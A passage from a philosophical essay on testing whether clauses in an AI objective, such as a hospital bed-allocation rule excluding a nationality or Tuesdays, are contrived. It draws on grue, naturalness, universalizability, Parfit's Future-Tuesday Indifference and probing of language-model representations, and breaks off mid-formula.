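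Scientists also compare models and suspect the one that differs from the rest. Powers thinks this is little help in ethics, where the models mostly agree on easy cases and the disagreements are what we want to resolve. Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are equally good in every other relevant respect, and adds that it is hard to know which respects are relevant. A measure that flags clauses for their length uses simplicity as more than a tiebreaker.

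### Powers's remedy

Powers proposes to use the descriptions of cases to restrict which ones a model has to fit. Theorists should give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. Telling theorists to fit only correct verdicts would not help, because that amounts to telling people to get better at ethics.

The trolley problem shows how this works. In the original case, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both cases, so a model designed for one should also handle the other. In Frances Kamm's more elaborate Tractor Case, the five people are also in the path of a deadly tractor, which will stop only if the diverted trolley hits the one person. The rule would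 probably need an extra condition about tractors to generate this case. Powers suggests that if a model gives a strange answer here, the mistake may have been applying it to this case at all, and the model may not need revising.

A philosopher can reasonably follow this advice and set the Tractor Case aside, but a bed allocator has to do something with every patient, even if it only refers the unusual ones to a doctor. The test could also exclude the wrong cases. A simple rule such as "several patients need a bed and there are too few" generates most of the cases an allocator will face, but not the case of a patient who needs a bed and does not want it. That case requires a further condition, so a designer who followed the advice too strictly might leave out informed refusal.

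Powers allows that some cases that fail the test may be extremely important for other reasons, and that there is no formula for deciding when a generating rule has become too complex. The remedy is therefore more useful as a way to avoid adding many clauses for exotic cases than as a reason to delete a clause that protects a real group of patients.

### Whether the scientific arguments carry over

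A different argument treats simplicity as evidence of truth. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and philosophers disagree about whether they may choose between philosophical theories the same way. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Michael Huemer surveyed the best justifications for simplicity in science and concluded that none of them extends naturally to typical philosophical disputes, and that Elliott Sober reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Both focused mainly on disputes about what exists, such as whether there are minds distinct from bodies.

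Zhao adapts one of Sober's arguments to ethics. Two students are very likely to hand in identical essays if they worked together and almost certain not to if they worked separately, so identical essays favour the explanation with a single cause. Similarly, there are two ways to explain why it is wrong to injure people, break promises and fail to repay kindness. Monists say that all these acts share some feature, such as causing suffering, that makes them wrong. Pluralists say that there are several basic duties with nothing deeper in common. Pluralism allows $2^n$ combinations of moral facts if there are $n$ possible duties, while monism allows only $m$ if there are $m$ features that might make acts wrong.

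Suppose there are ten kinds of act and twenty candidate features. If all combinations are equally likely under pluralism, it gives the actual pattern a probability of 1/1,024, while monism gives it 1/20. The evidence then favours monism by about 51 to 1, so a pluralist would still favour pluralism only if they had started out more than 51 times as confident in it as in monism.

This result depends heavily on assuming that each duty has only a 50% chance of holding. Few pluralists think that injuring people was as likely to be fine as wrong. If each of the ten acts has a 90% chance of being wrong, the probability that all ten are wrong is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. That is seven times the monist figure, so the same evidence now favours pluralism.

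Lange has another worry about this reasoning. Suppose we replace the theory that the students worked separately with the theory that they worked separately and happened to write identical essays. The new theory predicts the identical essays with certainty, just as the theory that they collaborated does. The coincidence is still hard to believe, but it now lowers the theory's initial plausibility rather than its fit with the evidence. Similarly, a moral rule that lists all its own exceptions gives the expected verdict every time, so any objection to its complexity has to be that such a rule was unlikely in the first place.

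One reason to think a simpler moral rule is more likely to be right is that few rules have short descriptions. Suppose we consider it equally likely that the right rule is simple or complex, and that there are ten simple candidates and 1,000 complex ones. Each simple rule then has a 5% chance of being right, and each complex rule 0.05%. But the right rule is still as likely to be complex as simple, and someone who picks a simple rule without further evidence has a 95% chance of being wrong.

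Lange thinks simplicity can count in favor of a philosophical account of the norms behind a social practice, though its weight varies from case to case. It counts for more when the things to be explained share a very specific property, since separate causes are unlikely to produce the same one, and for less when there are many apparently different things to unify. For example, Lange gives simplicity little weight in debates about scientific explanation, because philosophers have proposed at least eleven varieties of it.

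By this standard, simplicity should have only modest weight in ethics as a whole. Wrongs such as lying, assault, ingratitude and neglect seem at least as varied as the kinds of scientific explanation. Simplicity might deserve more weight within a narrow practice like allocating beds, where a single rule has fewer kinds of case to cover.

### The pluralist answer

W. D. Ross, the best-known pluralist about duty, wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". On this view, a preference for few principles is a matter of taste and does not justify giving up a judgement that seems clearly right.

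Zhao examines consistency, simplicity and depth, three features that moral philosophers often want in a theory. A theory is consistent if its principles never contradict one another, simple if it has few principles and few basic moral concepts, and deep if its principles are far enough removed from particular cases to explain them. The question is how much agreement with our existing judgements we should give up to gain these features.

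Zhao thinks that, if there are moral truths, the answer depends on how strongly simplicity and depth indicate truth, how simple we expected morality to be, and how far we trust our judgements. Ross thought the basic duties were self-evident, so it made sense for him to keep them all. Huemer has doubts about simplicity in debates about what exists, but he is much more willing to revise common moral opinion because he thinks bias and other unreliable processes may have produced many of our intuitions. Ross and Huemer disagree mainly about the error rate in Hanson's argument.

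Zhao argues that if there are no moral truths, it is hard to justify giving up many judgements for a neater theory. Ease of use does little to justify this, since most people already make everyday moral judgements without effort, and even a simple theory can be hard to use. Applying utilitarianism directly, for example, can require forecasting everything that might follow from each option, even though the theory takes only one sentence to state.

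Someone might also favor simple theories as a matter of taste. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett admitted that his desire for general principles was personal. Zhao objects that moral rules apply to other people, and it would be wrong to condemn them based on a preference they do not share. This objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to a developer who shortens an objective for elegance, since patients would bear the consequences.

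Zhao also discusses Shelly Kagan's attack on "dangling distinctions", distinctions that we treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains why. Kagan imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped, but this match does not justify the principle.

This test handles the hospital clauses better than counting bits does. It flags the clauses about nationality and Tuesday, which no more general idea explains, but not the exception for refusal or futility, which follows from the idea that beds should go to people who want treatment and can benefit from it. But applying the test requires moral judgement about what explains what, and the form of a clause doesn't settle that.

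Zhao has several objections to banning dangling distinctions. Most of us accept some of these distinctions even on reflection, such as the one between friends and strangers. We also think that drowning someone is much worse than failing to save them, and many people would be more confident of this than of any general ban. Explanations also have to end somewhere, and Kagan's own end at the distinction between producing the most good and producing less. These are good objections to deleting every dangling distinction, but weaker objections to flagging them, since a reviewer can look at the distinction between drowning someone and letting them drown and decide to keep it.

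One can also give general principles priority without wanting only a few. Nye, in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015), argues that a principle which still seems true once we fully understand it should outrank our intuitions about cases. He too considers a slaveholder, one whose intuitions depend on race. Thinking about more cases might never correct him, because the same prejudice would affect his intuition about each one. It might help to point out that race amounts to superficial traits, such as skin colour and hair texture, that come from where one's ancestors lived, and to ask whether that could matter in itself. Nye counts Ross as a follower of this method, so the method is compatible with pluralism. The method would also catch the nationality clause, whose 12 bits were too few to attract attention.

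### Exceptions that people accept

If ordinary morality consisted of short rules applied as written, people would rarely allow exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, tested this with the rule against jumping queues. They recruited 407 people online and kept the data from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about queues in one of three places (12 scenarios at a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security) and said whether it was acceptable to skip the queue. In one scenario, a customer has dropped his spoon and wants another. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

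They also answered seven questions about each scenario. Five were about how much better or worse off various people would be, including the person who skipped the queue and the first, middle and last people in it. One was about how likely the situation was, and the last was about how things would go if everyone in that situation skipped the queue, a test the researchers call universalization.

Acceptance varied by degrees from one scenario to another, whereas it would have been low in all of them if participants had simply applied the rule. The researchers also considered a rule with one exception, that people may skip the queue if they do not want the main service it is for. This would allow the customer with the spoon to go ahead but not someone who wants to buy a sandwich. The scenarios did not divide into two clear groups, as they should have if participants were following this rule.

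Of the seven questions, universalization had the strongest correlation with the verdicts. The costs to others had a detectable influence, but the benefit to the person skipping the queue did not. These correlations do not show how people reached their verdicts, since someone who had already decided that queue-jumping was fine might have understated the harm. But half the participants gave their verdicts before answering the other questions and half gave them afterwards, and the order made no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios. These judgements seem less fragile than the ones about a 90% chance of success.

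The results suggest one way to reconcile simple principles with many exceptions. A rulebook that tried to list every acceptable reason for skipping a queue would be long and still miss some, but the short question "what if everyone in this situation did that?" might generate most of them. A monist could therefore accept all the exceptions and say that they come from one principle. Similarly, a long list of clauses in an AI objective may be justified by something much shorter that nobody has written down, and counting the bits in the list would not reveal it.

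The experiment is evidence that people don't judge actions by a rule's wording alone. Every scenario involved skipping the queue, which the wording forbids, yet participants accepted some much more readily than others. It is less clear whether they were following the rule's purpose instead. Replacing a spoon hardly interferes with the purpose of a queue for ordering food, but it also delays the other customers very little, and the study did not separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need cases in which someone obeys the wording but defeats the purpose, such as a customer who waits his turn at the deli and then orders for forty friends.

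## Testing for grue-like predicates and natural properties

In the queue study, one short question could account for a long list of exceptions. Conversely, one short word can stand for a contrived condition. Suppose a hospital's programmers define "eligible" as "severely ill, unless the request arrived on a Tuesday after 1 January 2030". The rule "admit eligible patients" then looks simple, and a bit count reveals the problem only if it includes the definition. Another approach is to check whether the terms in a clause group together cases that resemble each other.

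### Why evidence for green is also evidence for grue

Goodman's example starts from a fixed date, which can be 1 January 2030 again. An object is grue if either

- someone observes it before that date and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before that date and it is blue.

An emerald doesn't have to change colour on the cutoff date to remain grue. An emerald that a jeweller looked at in 1990 is grue because it is green, and it will still be grue in 2031. An emerald that stays in the ground until 2031 is grue only if it is blue.

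Every emerald observed so far is green, and because people observed them all before 2030, every one is also grue. If a thousand of these emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green, they seem to give equal support to the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the first claim implies that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

More emeralds would not help. If $E$ is the record of emeralds so far, Bayes' theorem gives

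$$\frac{P(\text{all grue} \mid E)}{P(\text{all green} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{all grue})}{P(E \mid \text{all green})} \times \frac{P(\text{all grue})}{P(\text{all green})}.$$

Both hypotheses predict the recorded colours perfectly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought the grue hypothesis a thousand times less likely before seeing any emeralds should still think so after seeing a million. Nearly everyone starts with odds like these, but it is hard to explain why they should.

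A reviewer of the hospital's records faces the same problem. Admissions up to 2026 fit the plain severity rule and the rule with the Tuesday clause equally well, so past decisions alone give no reason to reject the clause.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer relies on the history of our words. A predicate is projectible if it can appear in generalizations that gain support from their instances. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, whereas finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the same of the next man. People have projected "green" from observed things to unobserved ones countless times, mostly with success, and Goodman called a predicate with such a record entrenched. Nobody has used "grue" this way, so when the green and grue hypotheses conflict, we should prefer the green one. A new predicate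 can inherit some entrenchment from related older ones, since otherwise science could hardly introduce any.

No source turns entrenchment into a test for clauses, but a reviewer could, for example, build one from past triage protocols and admission policies. For each term in a clause, the reviewer would count the policies that used the term to decide new cases and that hospitals kept after checking the results. The clause's score would be the lowest of these counts. If the counts were 120 for "refused", 60 for "futile", 45 for "nationality" and 1 for "Tuesday", a threshold of ten would flag the Tuesday clause but not the justified exception. A threshold on bits could separate the two only by a narrow margin.

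The nationality clause passes too, because nationality has a record of successful projection. For example, a clerk who predicts from a patient's nationality that he will need an interpreter is often right. Race and sex have even longer records. But entrenchment measures how well a term has served people in making predictions, not whether it is a good reason to deny someone a bed. The term will also look more normal the more often hospitals have discriminated by nationality.

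The test would also raise false alarms about moral and medical advances. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that patients whose brains had permanently stopped functioning be considered dead. A year earlier, a clause about withdrawing ventilators from such patients would have relied on a category with almost no history.

### Naturalness

Lewis looked for the difference between green and grue in the things themselves. In *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, Mokriski (2020) sets out the traditional version of this view, on which the perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, such as mass and spin. Every other property has a canonical definition, which builds it from perfectly natural properties using logical words like "and", "or" and "not". A property is more natural when this definition is less gerrymandered, which depends on the definition's length, its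 complexity and how miscellaneous its ingredients are.

The canonical definition of green is presumably enormous, but the definition of grue contains all of it, along with the definition of blue, the idea of observation and a date. Mokriski also gives the example of being a person not born on a Tuesday, which is much less natural than being a person.

Lewis's measure is close to description length in one privileged code. The hospital could choose its own 16 basic features when it counted bits, but on Lewis's view the basic terms must stand for fundamental properties.

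Nobody can write out a canonical definition of "patient", so the measure needs a substitute. Mokriski suggests comparing ordinary definitions. If the words in them are about equally natural, the more contrived ordinary definition will usually correspond to the more contrived canonical one. This fails for a language with a basic word like "gricular", meaning green or circular. Similarly, someone who grew up with "grue" might think that "green" was the word whose definition mentions a date. Other philosophers, including Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, treat degrees of naturalness as basic facts that have no definition. Mokriski worries that theorists would then find their own favourite properties more natural than their rivals'. An automatic test would have a worse problem, because there would be nothing to compute.

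As an illustration, a reviewer could apply Mokriski's version to a clause by choosing a base vocabulary from physiology, psychology and everyday action, then replacing each term in the clause with its definition until only base terms remained. The clause would score worse the longer the expanded version was, the more "or"s it contained and the more unrelated subjects it drew on. "Nationality" expands into rules about birth, descent and naturalization, none of which concern illness. The test could therefore flag a clause that took only 12 bits to express when nationality counted as a basic feature.

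However, the justified exception does badly on this test. Competence is roughly the ability to understand and remember the relevant information, weigh it up and communicate a decision. Futility needs a separate definition based on what treatment can achieve. The clause joins these two rather different ideas with "or", much as "gricular" joins a colour and a shape. Consent, promises and ownership would also look contrived on this test, although many of our best moral rules depend on them.

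The clause "unless the patient has blood group AB" picks out people with two particular antigens on their red blood cells. This is a real biological similarity, and doctors have used it successfully for about a century, but it is an absurd reason to refuse someone an ordinary bed.

### Banning dates, places and names

The simplest test would flag any clause that mentions a particular date, place, person or organisation. Rudolf Carnap suggested something similar for induction in 1947. He treated purely qualitative properties, which one can express without naming any individual thing, as projectible, but not purely positional ones, which only identify an individual or position. Mixed properties, which include grue, would need further study. Richard Swinburne later distinguished terms by what someone needs to know to apply them. One can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but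 one needs the date to tell whether it is grue.

R. M. Hare made a related requirement central to ethics. He held that moral judgements are universalizable: anyone who judges one case has to make the same judgement about every case with the same universal properties, which are those one can describe without naming individuals. If I say you ought to repay your debt to me, I have to agree that I ought to repay mine to you when our positions are reversed. Hare also distinguished universal principles from general ones. "Never lie" is more general than "never lie except to protect someone from a murderer", but both are universal because neither names anyone.

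Unlike a bit count, this requirement doesn't penalize exceptions for their length, so the exception for informed refusal or futility can be as long as necessary. The nationality clause fails because it names a country, and the Tuesday clause fails because it contains a date. The plain severity rule passes, so a ban on names gets all four of the hospital's original cases right. Existing software that finds names and dates in text could apply much of the ban automatically.

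It is also very easy to evade. If the nationality in question is Swiss, a developer could write "unless the patient is a citizen of a landlocked country with a square flag and more than a million inhabitants", which contains no names but fits only Switzerland. (Vatican City is also landlocked and has a square flag, but it has fewer than a thousand residents.) John Rawls tried to exclude principles that use either proper names or rigged descriptions like this one, but he relied on our intuitions to recognise them.

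If the hospital's code had yes-or-no features for all three conditions, the rigged clause would take 18 bits instead of 12, so a developer who hides a name from the test for names makes the clause easier to catch with the test for length. But a worse clause, "unless the patient is a foreign national", passes both tests because it names no country and takes only 6 bits. A person could sincerely apply it everywhere, agreeing that hospitals abroad should turn that person away too. Hare admitted that a fanatic willing to accept the consequences for himself could meet the formal requirement even with a monstrous principle. Hare's wider demand was that people point to a relevant difference between cases, which a check on vocabulary can't test.

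Swinburne's distinction suggests a version of the test that is harder to evade, though no source proposes it for objectives. A reviewer could hide the fields for nationality, address and calendar date, keep intervals such as age and waiting time, and see whether anyone can still apply the clause. Nobody could apply the clause about the square flag without knowing the patient's country. But a clause about the language a patient speaks at home would still pass, even if it excluded nearly the same people.

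The table gives rough verdicts for the simplest form of each test.

| Clause | Entrenched terms | Natural ingredients | No names or dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed refusal, or futility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nationality | Yes | No | No |
| Tuesday after 1 January 2030 | No | No | No |
| Blood group AB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clause with the best record has no justification at all.

Names can also appear in justified clauses. For example, a hospital might give priority to residents of Leeds because they have no other hospital nearby. The developer could replace "residents of Leeds" with "people who have no other hospital nearby" and check whether both versions select the same patients. If they do, the name was only shorthand for the general description.

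### Pain on Tuesdays and the one-mile line

Grue-like distinctions can affect what someone cares about as well as what they predict. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. He has no false beliefs that might explain this, since he knows that the agony will be his, that it will be much worse than the pain on Wednesday, and that the calendar is a convention.

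Parfit's other example is Within-a-Mile Altruism. A man gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people less than a mile from his home, but he won't help people who live a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about people more than a mile away, not because he wants to limit how much he gives.

Parfit considers both men irrational, in the sense of being open to rational criticism. Each man's concern is weaker because of a property that is "purely positional" and that "draws an arbitrary line". Both parts of this complaint seem to matter. Many people care less about pain the further off it is, which is also a positional difference, but their concern fades in proportion to the distance. Parfit thinks this is easier to defend than the attitude of a man who cares equally about the whole of the next year and half as much about everything after it. It is hard to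 see why pain should matter half as much in week 53 as in week 52. Yet this man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, since the three weeks would count for only one and a half.

Parfit says that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. The complete egoist therefore escapes a criticism that applies to the within-a-mile altruist, although the egoist helps fewer people. Similarly, if a reviewer flagged a one-mile line in an AI's objective, a developer could satisfy a test for arbitrary lines either by extending the AI's concern to everyone or by removing the concern altogether.

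*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a blog post, criticizes both men for drawing ad hoc distinctions and failing to treat like cases alike. One commenter replies that it can make sense to get a week's unpleasantness over with on one day, which might as well be Tuesday. In response, the blog accepts arbitrary choices of means, but not of ultimate ends. This distinction matters for written specifications. OpenAI's specification gives users under 18 extra safeguards, presumably because age is a workable stand-in for maturity, and a ban on sharp lines would ignore that purpose.

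Another commenter asks where the demand to generalize should stop. If caring about every day is more coherent than leaving out Tuesdays, caring about every person might be more coherent than caring only about oneself, and caring about every organism and every object more coherent still. The simplest preference would rank all outcomes equally. The author answers that some distinctions, such as that between happiness and misery, do matter. This seems right, but the author is then no longer criticizing preferences by their form alone.

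Parfit's later view makes the same concession. *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) quotes a passage from his *On What Matters* in which a preference between two things is arbitrary if no facts about them give us any reason for it. Parfit denies that people who think rationality is purely procedural can object to a preference on this ground. On his account, they would have to say that the day of the week is a bad reason for a preference, which they can't derive from a rule about the form of preferences.

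Other attitudes to time also make it doubtful that position alone makes a distinction arbitrary. According to *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time-Biases*, many philosophers reject a bias towards the near future but accept a bias towards the future as a whole, such as preferring that a painful operation is already over. Both biases depend on when something happens, so a test for positional terms would flag both. Craig Callender has challenged the principle that rational preferences must be non-arbitrary, and *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting* (Smartt 2021) defends it against part of his challenge.

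### Street's reply

Sharon Street defends Future-Tuesday Indifference by asking what a person who had it would be like. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her argument and replies to it. In Parfit's version, the man doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday until midnight, when that Tuesday begins. On Monday it makes sense to him to schedule agony for Tuesday, but on Tuesday he would do anything to escape it. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. His apparent irrationality might therefore be a conflict between two agents.

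Street therefore imagines Indy, who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached on those days, like a monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so his preference no longer seems obviously irrational.

The reply is that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays themselves. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preference depends on how the pain feels, which only happens to coincide with the day. To separate the two, suppose a machine can give Indy either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. On that Tuesday he would believe it was Wednesday, so his detachment would never start. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all,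 and if he chooses Tuesday, his attitude looks as irrational as Parfit said it was.

I find this convincing as a reply about Indy, but it doesn't address Street's more general view that what matters to someone depends on their own attitudes.

Reviewers can also use the thought experiment to test a suspicious date. If a hospital's objective mentions Tuesdays, they can ask what else is true on Tuesdays and then imagine a Tuesday when it is false. For example, the ward may have no surgeon on Tuesdays. If the developers would drop the clause as soon as a surgeon became available, the date stood for a real difference, and they should write that difference into the objective. If they would keep the clause anyway, they have the preference that Parfit described.

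*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* notes that Nick Bostrom used Parfit's example in discussing the orthogonality thesis, and uses the same example to question it. The thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, a very capable system could have a goal that makes an exception for Tuesdays, and making the system more intelligent would not remove the exception.

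### Naturalness and the meaning of moral words

So far, a lack of naturalness has at best been a sign that something is odd. Some philosophers give naturalness a much larger role and hold that it helps determine what moral words mean.

Our past use of "green" fits grue as well as green, so Lewis concluded that use alone can't settle what a word refers to. Mokriski defends the view that a word refers to the property that best balances naturalness and fit with our use of the word. Highly natural properties are therefore "reference magnets", which words refer to easily even when speakers make some mistakes.

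Dunaway and McPherson, among others, apply this idea to a puzzle about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "right" to guide action and settle disputes, as we do, but they judge acts mostly by consequences, while we judge them mostly by duties. If use alone fixed the word's meaning, the two groups would be talking about different properties and would not really disagree. But if one highly natural property is close to both patterns of use, both groups could be referring to it, and one group could be wrong about it.

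If this theory is correct, a rule's unnaturalness is evidence that it misdescribes what is right. Mokriski uses the theory to compare three views of when an act is permissible. Act utilitarianism judges each act by the well-being it produces. This is short and natural, but it fits our judgements badly, since it would permit a murder whenever the murder did the most good. Ross's pluralism fits much better, but its definition keeps growing. It starts with promoting the good, then adds prohibitions $C_i$, such as breaking a promise, each with its own exceptions $E_{i,j}$, such as saving someone from severe distress. A permissible act has to promote the good without doing anything of the form

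$$C_i \text{ and not } (E_{i,1} \text{ or } E_{i,2} \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } E_{i,m}).$$

Pluralists also have to say how much good is enough, how to weigh knowledge against well-being, and how much priority to give to friends, the worse off and the deserving. Mokriski asks why the required amount of good should be $Q$ and not slightly more or less. Countless other definitions differ only in one such number or exception, and choosing one over the others looks arbitrary.

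Mokriski prefers rule utilitarianism, on which an act is permissible if it follows the rules that would have the greatest expected value for everyone's well-being if generally accepted. These rules would probably require people to keep promises, with exceptions, and would let them pursue their own projects and friendships. Rules that demanded too much would be hard to teach, and people would keep breaking them. The theory can therefore imply a long list of exceptions without including them in its definition.

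This is a good argument for checking what justifies a clause before calling it contrived. The exception for informed refusal might belong to the best set of rules because sick people would avoid a hospital that treated them against their will. The nationality clause would be harder to justify, because the definition counts everyone's well-being equally. Naturalness gives some support to counting everyone equally, since "everyone" is a more natural group than "everyone except the Swiss". But people who insist on it usually have moral reasons that have little to do with how natural the group is.

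The argument also rests on assumptions about naturalness that Mokriski admits are highly controversial, including that ordinary definitions are a good guide to canonical ones. Another assumption is that moral properties are identical to ordinary properties of the kind science can study. If rightness is fundamental, it is perfectly natural whichever theory describes it correctly, and all three theories tie. They also tie if "right" means whatever an idealized person would approve of. Mokriski thinks this might be the pluralist's best response to the argument.

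Even with these assumptions, naturalness has to outweigh some bad results. The best rules might differ slightly from our intuitions about where to draw lines, and in a world with very different people they might permit torture. Mokriski gives less weight to far-fetched cases and expects naturalness to make up for the remaining mismatch. A reader who doubts that naturalness matters this much will treat these cases as ordinary counterexamples.

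### Whether to act on the more natural property

Suppose philosophers established that maximizing happiness was the most natural property that fits our use of "right". A person could accept this and still wonder whether maximizing happiness was right. Biologists arguing about whether viruses are alive may only want the best classification, but someone deciding whether to sacrifice one patient for five others wants to know more than how best to classify the choice.

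Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, develops a stronger form of this objection. Clarke-Doane grants Timothy Williamson's view that there are moral truths independent of our minds and that we know many of them. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, in whatever sense of "ought" we like. People on something like Moral Twin Earth use a different notion, ought\*, and it is equally true that we ought\* not to kill the one. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on.

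Williamson suggests that one community's notion might be more natural than the other's. Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. If naturalness is not normative, it has no bearing on what to do. Matti Eklund gives the example of two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word picks out a more natural property, because all the food its members like contains a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that they have better taste. If naturalness is normative, the other community can have its own notion, natural\*, by which ought\* ranks higher. The choice between natural and natural\* then raises the same problem.

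Something similar could happen with AI objectives. Two teams might build systems that allocate hospital beds using slightly different notions of "need", and one team might prove that its notion has the shorter canonical definition. That is a fact about the two words, and it doesn't give the other team a reason to turn away a patient whom only its own system would admit.

However, Clarke-Doane's objection applies not only to naturalness but to any factual claim about what we ought to do or have most reason to do, since there could always be a twin notion of a reason. Clarke-Doane accepts this, and thinks the only way out is to treat a judgement about what one ought to do as a decision rather than a belief in some fact. The objection therefore doesn't favor asking for reasons over measuring naturalness. It also doesn't rule out using naturalness as a flag, since a flag does not have to settle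 what to do. The flag would be useful if clauses built from unnatural properties were unjustified more often than other clauses.

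## Comparing a distinction with a model's own categories

A trained network is easier to examine than Lewis's canonical definitions. During training, it grouped a vast number of cases in whatever way helped it predict text or label pictures. On the third measure, a clause looks arbitrary if it divides those groups.

### From a clause to two groups of numbers

Suppose a reviewer wants to test the hospital's nationality clause. They collect 500 patient records that fall under the clause and 500 that don't, matched for severity, age and anything else that might give the groups away. They feed each record to a language model, which processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer turns the record into a new representation, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The reviewer saves the representation $h$ from one layer and trains a probe on most of the records. The simplest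 kind is a linear probe, which computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $w$ has one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for records the clause covers and close to 0 for the others. The probe separates the two groups with a flat boundary. If it sorts the held-out records correctly, the model encodes the distinction in an easily accessible form. If it does little better than guessing, the reviewer flags the clause.

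The reviewer needs to run this test on a model that has never trained on the objective, such as the general language model from which the developers built the reward model. A reward model that has learned the clause is unsuitable because it usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer. If the clause lowers the score sharply, those numbers must encode the distinction, however contrived it is.

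Nobody seems to have run the test on clauses like the hospital's, so these predictions are guesses. A model trained on a lot of medical writing probably separates patients who refuse treatment or can't benefit from it from other patients, because doctors write about them so differently. It probably separates nationalities as well. The Tuesday distinction is harder if the records give dates in figures, since the model would have to work out that 14 March 2034 is a Tuesday. If these guesses are right, the measure would flag the Tuesday clause, pass the justified exception and miss the nationality clause. It would get three of the four hospital cases right, compared with two for the crude length test.

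However, if the admissions software prints the day of the week next to the date, the probe only needs to detect the word "Tuesday". The flag disappears, although the clause still applies to the same patients.

### A baseline of random labels

High accuracy can come from the probe rather than the representations, because a large probe with enough examples can memorise almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes used representations from ELMo, an early language model, to label English words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 tags in total. They also built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy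 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer is an intermediate step that lets the probe draw curved boundaries. All three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one was nearly as accurate on meaningless tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned.

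In the hospital example, a reviewer could build a control task by assigning nationalities to two groups at random. If a clause excludes a dozen nationalities from one part of the world, a probe can use what the model has learned about geography, and selectivity will be high. If the developer chose the dozen at random, the clause is itself a control task, and selectivity will be about zero. The measure would flag the random list but not the regional one, although the regional ban is no fairer.

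Choosing a suitable control task is hard. In Hewitt and Liang's, each word always has the same tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be too trivial and too unlike natural language to be a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting method got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that representations contribute nothing to predicting random labels.

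Selectivity is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a check on whether high accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's own capacity. Some recent controls target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes were scored on the probability that they rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one language model and 0.263 on another.

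A hospital reviewer could copy this design by shuffling a clause's labels among patients on the same ward. If all the refusals came from intensive care, an ordinary probe might only be detecting that ward.

### The bits a probe needs

A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure the effort needed to achieve it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort by the fewest bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver. Both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels.

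In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has learned anything before the first block, so each of its labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out. The total is

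$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

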